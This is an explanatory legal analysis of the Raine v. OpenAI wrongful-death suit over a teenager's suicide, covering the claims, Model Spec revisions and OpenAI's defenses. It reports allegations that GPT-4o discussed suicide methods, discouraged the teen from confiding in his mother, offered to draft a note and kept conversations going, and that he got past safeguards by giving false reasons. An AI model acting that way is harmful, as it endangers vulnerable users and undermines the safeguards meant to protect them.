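# OpenAI's legal defense in Raine v. OpenAI

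## What do the Raines allege, and how far has the case got?

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it in the San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025 (case number CGC-25-628528). They are suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, along with unnamed employees and investors. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product and that its defects led to Adam's death. OpenAI denies responsibility. As of December 2026, no jury has heard the case.

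Much of the public detail about Adam's conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed on October 22, 2025 to replace the August version. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He asked about geometry and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for teen drivers. In late fall he began to write about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. The family alleges that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with the program. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents learned of the conversations only when they searched his devices afterwards.

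Adam was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The family alleges that the model discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The transcripts also show the model suggesting that he seek help. The family's lawyers call these suggestions perfunctory, while OpenAI relies heavily on them.

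### The seven claims

The first four claims allege a bad design and a missing warning, each under both strict liability and negligence. The family must prove that OpenAI was careless for the negligence claims, but only that the product was defective for the strict liability claims.

1. Strict liability, design defect: GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits, and the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death.
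2. Strict liability, failure to warn: OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew of or could have known of, and the missing warning was a substantial factor in the death.
3. Negligence, design defect: OpenAI owed its users reasonable care and designed GPT-4o in a way that a reasonably careful company would not have.
4. Negligence, failure to warn: a reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents of the risks, including emotional dependence.
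5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law: OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent and cost Adam money, namely his monthly subscription fee.
6. Wrongful death: the defendants' wrongful acts caused the death, and the parents themselves suffered a loss, such as Adam's companionship and future support.
7. Survival action: Adam would have had a valid claim of his own had he lived, and it passes to his parents, who can seek damages for what he suffered before he died.

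The strict liability claims also depend on ChatGPT counting as a "product". The family's lawyers plead that it is one, or at least "product-like software". Besides money, the family wants a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits.

### Did OpenAI remove its safeguards?

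In August the family mainly accused OpenAI of rushing the release of GPT-4o. They alleged that Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The October complaint also alleged that OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's rules twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, so that a program once told to refuse conversations about self-harm was now told to continue them. The rules are public, so anyone can compare the allegation with their wording.

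The Raines' argument starts with OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, which called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Edelson PC treats this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording seems narrower. It covers requests for a type of content, and a teenager who writes that he feels suicidal is not obviously requesting such content.

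On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. On mental health, the assistant was now supposed to give users room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". That is a real change, and the family describes it fairly. But the same version also barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, as Ostrovsky (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Ostrovsky that the two instructions contradict each other and that giving a computer contradictory rules will cause problems.

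The family's lawyers say the 2024 document "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. But OpenAI called its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) a first draft and wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used in training. So the published Spec cannot show what OpenAI taught GPT-4o before launch. The internal training documents might, but the family would have to get them through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

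The family's allegation about the February 12, 2025 revision does not fully match the text. The family says OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and left only an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The list did omit self-harm, but the phrase about imminent harm comes from a different rule, whose examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include a gas leak, unsteady scaffolding and a first attempt with a chainsaw. Two rules further down, a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm" begins: "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." OpenAI ranked it at platform level, so neither users nor developers can override it. In the accompanying example, a user asks about suicide methods. The approved reply declines and gives a crisis line, and OpenAI labels a reply that answers the question a violation.

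The complaint acknowledges this sentence, but the lawyers argue that OpenAI knew the safeguard did not work. The family's press summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes the ban on encouragement as "downgraded" to taking care in risky situations, which the published text contradicts. The text also weakens the lawyers' point about an instruction to "assume best intentions". In the 2025 version, that instruction is in the rule on illicit behavior and applies only where "compliance is not disallowed for other reasons", and the self-harm rule is such a reason.

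The remaining allegation is narrower than the headline one. OpenAI did replace a rule that ChatGPT should refuse with a rule that it should stay in the conversation, but it kept the ban on enabling self-harm throughout. If the transcripts are accurate, ChatGPT broke that ban. This probably helps the family on the design claims, which depend on how the product performed, and hurts them where they need to show that OpenAI deliberately gave up the protection.

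The family's figures show Adam's use rising from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them containing self-harm language, to 300 a day and 17% in April. *News Alert* attributes the rise to the February revision, but according to the family's own chronology, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him by January. A teenager's worsening crisis could also have produced the same rise whatever the rules were. The May 2024 change does not have this timing problem, since it came before Adam started using ChatGPT.

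### From recklessness to willfulness

Edelson said the new allegation turned a case about recklessness into one about willfulness. The reasoning is that somebody has to decide to change a written rule, while a company can rush a launch without thinking about who might get hurt. He told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

The family did not add a claim that OpenAI meant to harm anyone, and none of the seven claims requires proof of that. The difference mostly affects how much money the family could recover. California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. In practice, the family would have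 to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead. Because OpenAI is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that knowledge, which is probably one reason the complaint focuses so much on Altman.

The family's best evidence that OpenAI knew its safeguards could weaken in long conversations may lie outside the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the family sued, describes how the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, quote another passage of the post, which says the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". They also cite OpenAI's report on its later model, GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions seeking self-harm instructions and 73.5% in longer conversations. Both documents date from August 2025,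 after Adam's death. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", and the case for punitive damages depends largely on when it did.

### OpenAI answers without a demurrer

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI filed its answer, the document in which a defendant responds to a complaint. An answer can include a general denial, which denies every allegation and leaves the plaintiff to prove them, and affirmative defenses, which are reasons the defendant should win or pay less even if the allegations are true. OpenAI denied that it was to blame and argued, among other things, that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

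OpenAI did not file a demurrer, which most large defendants would be expected to try first. A demurrer is California's version of a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the alleged facts, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim. It could have ended some or all of the claims before OpenAI had to defend them on the evidence, but if it had failed, the family would have had an early ruling in their favor. Edelson took OpenAI's decision to skip this step as a sign that its legal arguments were weak, and expected a jury trial in 2026.

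The inference about weakness looks too strong, because OpenAI gave up very little by not demurring. Under section 430.80 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant who does not demur can still object that the complaint fails to state a valid claim, which is the main thing a demurrer tests, or that the court has no jurisdiction over the subject. OpenAI can raise the first objection in a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which is much like a demurrer filed after the answer. It can also seek summary judgment, where the judge decides from the evidence whether there is anything for a jury to try. It keeps the affirmative defenses in its answer too, including misuse and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. OpenAI risked losing the objection that the complaint was vague, if it did not raise it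 in the answer, and any objection to being sued in California, which a company based in San Francisco could hardly have made.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that a demurrer would have obliged OpenAI to argue from the family's selection of the chats. OpenAI maintains that the full record matters, and wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that these cases involve circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings". It has still sought early dismissal elsewhere. In September 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans.

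### Twelve cases before one judge

In November 2025 lawyers for seven other plaintiffs petitioned for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from several courts before one judge, and asked to include *Raine*. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same product, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently. OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Coordination was likely to delay the Raines' case, the oldest of the group, because it would have to wait for the others.

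Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination after a hearing on January 30, 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated twelve cases as JCCP No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13, probably including a suit that Murphy left out for lack of proof of proper notice.) Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a judge was appointed to run the proceeding. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the pleadings, but the lawyers still had to negotiate in good faith over unfinished discovery. OpenAI no longer needed its own motion for a stay, which was due for argument on February 19.

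Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. By then, Microsoft was also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

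*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and that Tech Justice Law expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day in their own states' courts, largely over the company's claims that its products were safe. By December 5, 2026, no trial date, ruling on the pleadings, master complaint (a single complaint for the whole group) or settlement had become public in the coordinated cases. A jury trial in 2026, which Edelson expected, is now almost impossible.

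## What does OpenAI say caused Adam Raine's death, and do the chat logs bear it out?

In its answer, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it. In a blog post published the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said the original complaint included "selective portions" of his chats that needed more context, and warned that its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life.

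Bloomberg's report on the filing, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), quotes several of these facts. Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced "recurring suicidal thoughts and ideations" for several years before using it. In the weeks before he died, he also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". It also points to a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thinking, and to information he sought from another AI platform and an online suicide forum.

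The strongest version of OpenAI's account is that Adam would have been in grave danger even without ChatGPT. OpenAI says he had been at risk since childhood, he could find the same information elsewhere, and the people around him did not respond, while ChatGPT repeatedly told him to get help.

The two sides agree on part of this. Edelson PC quotes Adam telling ChatGPT, the day before he died, that he had been "suicidal since I was like 11". In late 2024 he wrote about the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. On March 10, 2025 he wrote that he had prepared to end his life many times but had never gone through with it. OpenAI can probably show a jury such messages even though Adam cannot testify, because section 1227 of California's Evidence Code lets a defendant in a wrongful death case use the dead person's statements against the family.

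### Three arguments from the same facts

OpenAI attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, in a sentence quoted in NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). Misuse is a defense in its own right and depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. The facts about Adam's history also support three arguments about causation: that ChatGPT was not a cause, that the suicide was a superseding cause, and that other people share the fault. The family recovers nothing for the death if a jury accepts either of the first two arguments, and recovers less if the jury only divides the fault.

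The family has to prove that ChatGPT was a cause of Adam's death under California's substantial-factor test. The standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause, so OpenAI cannot win just by showing that Adam had other problems. OpenAI has a better chance if it can show that he would have died even without ChatGPT, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

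On the design claims, "without it" means with a ChatGPT that had adequate safeguards, such as ending conversations about suicide methods, rather than with no ChatGPT at all. On the warning claims, it means in a household that knew the risks, and the family alleges that a proper warning would have let Adam's parents prevent or monitor his use. OpenAI's point about the forum and the other AI platform is relevant because a safer ChatGPT would not have stopped him from finding information elsewhere, but it answers only the allegation about information. The family also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and steered him away from his mother, and OpenAI would need a different answer to that.

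OpenAI would have to prove that the suicide was a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility even if the wrongdoer contributed to the death. In the leading California case on suicide, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow sued people whose threats and accusations, she alleged, had driven her husband to kill himself. Under *Tate*, a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. If the person understood the act and could have controlled it, the suicide is an independent event and the careless defendant is not liable. For a defendant who meant to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

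This rule is hard for families to overcome. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a federal appeals court applied it against the family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a school official threatened him with punishment. The Raines do not claim that OpenAI meant to distress Adam, so OpenAI will want the court to apply the rule for careless defendants, and it can argue that his months of planning show a degree of control. In the same logs, though, Adam told ChatGPT that he had chosen a date in August. He died in April, and the Raines will say that the last conversation changed his plan.

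The family would probably do better to argue that *Tate* is the wrong starting point. An event is not normally a superseding cause if it is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim over a hospital patient's suicide on roughly this basis, because the staff knew he was at risk. OpenAI built crisis safeguards because it expected suicidal users. It would reply that it is not a hospital, and that in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) the same court refused to make church counselors who were not therapists responsible for preventing a suicide. But *Nally* concerned a failure to prevent a death, and the Raines say that ChatGPT actively made things worse. It is also unclear how far *Tate* limits a strict liability claim, as opposed to a negligence claim.

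In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". Under comparative fault, a jury can assign each person a percentage of the fault, and California allows this in strict liability cases as well as negligence cases. Adam's share would reduce what his parents recover. The jury would judge him by what a reasonably careful 16-year-old of similar intelligence and experience would have done, rather than by an adult's standard.

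In a hypothetical verdict, a jury might put the parents' losses at $10 million, made up of $2 million in economic losses, such as future financial support, and $8 million in noneconomic losses, such as companionship. It might assign 60% of the fault to OpenAI, 25% to Adam and 15% to someone outside the family.

- Economic losses: Adam's 25% comes off, which leaves $1.5 million. The family can collect all of it from OpenAI, including the outsider's share.
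- Noneconomic losses: section 1431.2 of the Civil Code limits OpenAI to its own 60%, or $4.8 million.

OpenAI would owe $6.3 million instead of $10 million. If the suicide were a superseding cause, it would owe nothing.

OpenAI's argument about "others" applies in practice mainly to Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, though its wording obscures this. A jury can assign a share of fault only to people who were legally at fault. California does not generally require friends or acquaintances to rescue anyone, but parents owe their children reasonable care. Any share of fault assigned to the Raines would reduce their own damages by that share. Edelson said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

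### What the counts measure

Both sides support their accounts with numbers from the chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help "more than 100" times. The complaint counts how often ChatGPT and Adam each mentioned suicide. The family's lawyers also shared an analysis of Adam's account with the Washington Post, which in December 2025 published its counts of hotline warnings and of ChatGPT's references to the method by which Adam died. Storyboard18, a news site that summarized the Post's report, incorrectly credits those figures to the lawsuit.

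| Figure | What it counts | Period | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | ChatGPT's referrals to crisis resources and trusted people | Adam's use up to his death | OpenAI |
| 74 | ChatGPT's suicide hotline warnings | December 2024 to April 2025 | The family's lawyers, through the Washington Post |
| 243 | ChatGPT's mentions of the method | December 2024 to April 2025 | The family's lawyers, through the Washington Post |
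| 1,275 | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | September 2024 to April 11, 2025 | The family's lawyers, in the complaint |
| 213 | Adam's mentions of suicide | September 2024 to April 11, 2025 | The family's lawyers, in the complaint |

OpenAI's figure and the Post's 74 can both be correct, because a reply that told Adam to talk to someone he trusted, without giving a hotline, would count toward OpenAI's total but not the Post's. The periods may differ too. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI's count covers roughly nine months of use, while the family says he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, about seven months before he died.

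The family's lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Messages referring Adam to a suicide hotline probably contain the word "suicide", so the family's count probably includes some of the referrals OpenAI cites. ChatGPT also writes far more than its users do. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, describes one exchange in which Adam wrote about 30 words on having no other friends and ChatGPT replied with 384. With replies that long, ChatGPT would mention almost any topic more often than Adam did. The 243 mentions of the method could also include warnings.

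The family says the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, which TIME correctly described as a tenfold rise. Because Adam was also chatting much more, the number of these chats rose far faster, from about one a day or fewer to about 50 a day. But Edelson PC also alleges that the moderation system was flagging only a little over 20 messages a week by April. At 50 a day, the count would pass the system's whole total of 377 in just over a week. The two measures must be counting different things, perhaps keywords in one case and an automated judgment of risk in the other, but the *News Alert* does not explain its method. Both measures rose, which supports the family's claim that the crisis was getting worse and that OpenAI's systems could detect it, but does not show that ChatGPT was making it worse.

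### What ChatGPT wrote after the referrals

What ChatGPT said after each referral is more useful to know than the total number of referrals. Edelson PC says that when Adam wrote that he was going to kill himself that night, ChatGPT answered each message with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. The family objects that ChatGPT gave the referrals with, or just before, the information he wanted. Elsewhere, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all.

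If that is accurate, the number of referrals proves little. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that "simply mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation" does not interrupt the harm. The referrals do make it harder to argue that OpenAI had no safeguards or did not care whether Adam got help, and they support its claim that he ignored warnings. But they are weak evidence on causation, because a jury can believe both that ChatGPT recommended help a hundred times and that its other replies contributed to his death.

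The logs are more damaging to OpenAI's argument about the people around Adam. OpenAI relies on his statements that others ignored him, and the complaint includes one from late March, when he told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and she had said nothing. But two days earlier, he had written that only ChatGPT knew about his suicide attempts. The family also alleges that when he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there.

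These exchanges are a serious problem for OpenAI unless its full transcripts change their meaning. OpenAI can hardly blame Adam's mother for missing signs that ChatGPT advised him to hide. It would also have trouble claiming that ChatGPT consistently sent him to "trusted individuals". ChatGPT may well have referred him to people many times, but the family can point to at least two occasions when he was considering telling someone and ChatGPT advised against it.

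### Prior vulnerability cuts both ways

Adam's history gives OpenAI another explanation for his death, and a plausible one. He had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, and a jury might conclude that he would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote. The family can answer that he had survived those five years. Edelson PC describes four suicide attempts, all between March 22 and April 4, 2025, after ChatGPT had been discussing methods with him for weeks. This sequence fits the family's account, but it also fits an illness that was worsening for other reasons and led him to ask about methods.

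A defendant is generally liable for all the harm it causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a careless driver hits a man with brittle bones, the driver pays for every broken bone, even if another man would only have been bruised. So OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that a healthier teenager would have been unharmed. But the family must first show that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, and this rule does not help them do that. Adam's prior condition could lower the damages, because a jury values his parents' loss partly by how long he would probably have lived and in what health.

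The more obvious Adam's illness was, the harder it is for OpenAI to say that it could not have known about it. Nearly everything OpenAI cites about his history comes from what he typed into ChatGPT. The family alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the program his "primary lifeline". OpenAI directed its phrase "obvious signs of distress" at other people, but its own systems had months of such signs, in more detail than his family had. But those systems did not detect risk consistently. According to the complaint, the moderation system gave the last photograph he uploaded, which was directly relevant to his plans, a self-harm score of 0%. The family treats that score as a defect. OpenAI could use it to argue that it did not know how close he was to suicide, although ChatGPT's reply to the same photograph suggests that the model had understood the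 situation.

### The last hours

Edelson's main reply to OpenAI's account is that it omits Adam's final hours. He told NBC News that OpenAI and Altman cannot explain those hours, when, he said, ChatGPT gave Adam "a pep talk" and then offered to draft a note for him.

The complaint gives a slightly different order, with the offer to help write a suicide note coming before the final conversation. One passage dates the offer to the early morning of April 10, about a day before Adam died, and another to five days before his death. The final conversation took place on the night of April 10 to 11. The family alleges that in it ChatGPT helped Adam take alcohol from his parents without waking them, told him that what he had prepared could be fatal, and presented his wish to die as understandable. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, gave the same order when he told Tuquero that ChatGPT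 offered to write the note "and then on the night he died, it pushed him along".

The error about the note does not matter much. The last conversation is still the family's best evidence on causation, because Adam died a few hours later, leaving little time for anything else to intervene. It also weakens OpenAI's strongest argument, that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years. That history can explain why he was at risk, but not why he died that night, months before the date he had given.

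The passage partly supports OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation. Edelson PC quotes ChatGPT's last reply several times, but only one quotation includes "Let's just talk", which came near the end. OpenAI can present those words as an attempt to delay him. The family cites them as another example of ChatGPT keeping a suicidal teenager talking instead of sending him to real help. The fairer reading depends on the parts the lawyers left out.

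### Who wants the transcripts public?

OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts under seal with its answer, so the judge could read them but the public could not. It wrote that it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. This was considerate, but it also let OpenAI tell the public that the full transcripts cleared it without giving them a way to check.

On December 17, 2025, OpenAI updated its post to say that the Raines had chosen to keep only "a select portion" of the transcripts under seal, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. The family's choice suggests that they do not fear the release of the rest. The portion they want sealed could be purely private, or it could include some of the "difficult facts" OpenAI relies on.

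The two sides cannot decide between themselves whether the full conversations are sealed. Under California's rules of court, records are open by default. A judge may seal one only after finding that an overriding interest, such as privacy, outweighs the public's right to see it, and must seal as little as possible. The full conversations were still not public at the end of December 2025, and no decision on sealing them has been widely reported since.

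## Can the terms of use, misuse or Section 230 defeat the claims?

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke ChatGPT's terms of use and misused the program, and that Section 230 bars the family's claims. These defenses depend less on what the sealed transcripts contain.

### What a broken rule can prove

*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the NBC News report on OpenAI's answer, lists the terms the company cited. They require users under 18 to have consent from a parent or guardian, and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm" or bypassing its safeguards. Under the heading "Limitation of liability", users also accept that their use is "at your sole risk" and that they will not rely on the output as their only source of facts.

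Adam's breach of the rules of conduct does not by itself defeat a product defect claim. OpenAI can use the breach as evidence that it had told him not to use ChatGPT this way, which supports its misuse and comparative fault arguments. But the breach cannot show that OpenAI designed GPT-4o safely or that ChatGPT's replies played no part in his death. OpenAI seems not to have enforced the rules against him. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, and he was still using his account on the night he died.

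The sole-risk clause could help OpenAI more. A court might read it as an express assumption of risk, an advance agreement to accept a danger, in which case OpenAI would not be liable if that danger came about. California courts enforce such agreements against adults who join gyms or go white-water rafting, but they require clear wording, and half of this clause is about accuracy. The Raines are not suing over factual errors, unlike the radio host in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), who claimed that a false answer defamed him. A Georgia judge rejected his claim, relying partly on ChatGPT's disclaimers about accuracy.

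Without the contract, OpenAI could still argue that Adam knew the danger and went ahead anyway. California courts mostly treat that as comparative fault, so it would usually reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim.

State law also limits what a company can make its customers waive. Section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use a contractual disclaimer against a strict liability claim. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a 14-year-old girl with disabilities who drowned at a city summer camp, the court refused to enforce a release that covered gross negligence. So the sole-risk clause could realistically defeat only claims of ordinary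 negligence.

### A contract with a 16-year-old

The terms of use are unlikely to defeat the claims, because Adam was 16 and California lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts. Under section 6710 of the Family Code, a minor can do this before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, "the minor's heirs or personal representative" can do it instead. The Raines are suing partly as Adam's successors, so they can probably cancel the terms on his behalf. They would not need special wording. In *Berg v. Traylor* (2007), a case about a child actor's management contract, a state appeals court accepted any act or statement that clearly rejects the agreement.

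OpenAI could reply that a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations. A federal court accepted this argument in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), but the teenagers in that case were still using Facebook, whereas Adam's family wants no further service from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's point about parental consent also weakens its defense based on the terms of use. California courts sometimes enforce a waiver that a parent has signed for a child, such as one for a school activity. But if Adam's parents never consented to his using ChatGPT, they did not accept its terms for him either.

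The wrongful death claim belongs to Adam's parents and compensates them for their own loss, so he could not sign it away. But a valid waiver by him could still defeat it. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old signed a release before a scuba class and then drowned. The court held that the release was a complete defense to his family's claim, because he had agreed that the organizers owed him no duty of care. The parents of an adult ChatGPT user might therefore lose because of the user's contract with OpenAI. The Raines can avoid that result by canceling Adam's contract.

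### Was Adam's use foreseeable?

Under California's standard jury instruction on misuse, OpenAI must prove that Adam used ChatGPT in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that a jury should therefore treat this use as the sole cause of the harm. A use can be foreseeable even if it is forbidden or reckless. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), the seller of a bread truck argued that a collision was not a normal use of the truck, and the state supreme court answered that companies have to expect collisions. A jury that finds the misuse foreseeable can still count it as comparative fault.

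OpenAI's answer describes Adam's conduct as "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Of these, only unforeseeable use meets the test.

Adam sometimes gave ChatGPT false reasons for his questions, and this is the fact that helps OpenAI most. His parents acknowledge it and say he got past the warnings easily. A company can fairly complain when a customer lies to get something it would otherwise have refused. But people often lie to get around restrictions, and a safeguard that a teenager can easily get past may itself be a design flaw. The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested this kind of explanation to Adam. False reasons cannot explain ChatGPT's replies when he wrote openly about his suicide attempts.

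OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release, while Edelson says the company rushed it out without full testing. If OpenAI is right, the testing helps it against the negligence claims as evidence of reasonable care. But the testing also weakens the misuse defense, because a company that tests for a danger has foreseen it. The terms of use create the same problem, since forbidding people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm indicates that OpenAI foresaw they might.

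OpenAI's blog post of August 26, 2025 makes it even harder for the company to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions, and that it automatically blocked some unsafe replies, with stronger protections for minors. So it expected suicidal users, including young ones. The post also said that in a long exchange, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. This is close to what the family says happened to Adam. OpenAI added that its classifiers, the programs that score text for risk, had sometimes underestimated how serious content was and so failed to block it.

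OpenAI can point out that it published this more than four months after Adam died. The date matters a lot for punitive damages but less for misuse, which depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that a suicidal teenager would confide in ChatGPT for months. The family does not have to show that anyone foresaw exactly how the safeguards would break down.

The Raines may also be able to use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update had made replies that fell short of its desired behavior 65% to 80% less common. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it announced further changes to address risks that emerge gradually. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester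 Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases. The family could argue that the improvements show a safer design was possible, although OpenAI would answer that it did not have these methods in 2024.

Edelson replies that OpenAI blames Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This is fair about staying in the conversation, which the Model Spec called for, but it overstates the case on enabling self-harm, which the Model Spec prohibited. Misuse will probably fail as a complete defense either way. If ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended, Adam was using it normally, and if it broke OpenAI's rules, the product failed in a situation the company had prepared for.

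### Who wrote ChatGPT's replies?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, largely to protect websites from lawsuits over what their users post. If it applied here, it could end most of the case before trial. The federal appeals court covering California requires a defendant invoking the law to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that "another information content provider" supplied that information.

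ChatGPT probably counts as an interactive computer service, a term that covers most online services. Section 230 protection therefore depends on whether someone other than OpenAI provided the text that Adam read. The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so OpenAI can lose the protection by helping to create the harmful text, even if other people contributed to it.

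OpenAI could argue that other people supplied the content of ChatGPT's replies, since Adam typed the prompts and the model learned to write from text by millions of people. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a case for extending Section 230 to generative AI, by analogy with the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. But *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism, and the court avoided ruling on Section 230 in its companion case. The analogy is also not very convincing, because a recommendation algorithm selects something a person has already written, whereas ChatGPT generated new replies to Adam. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology.

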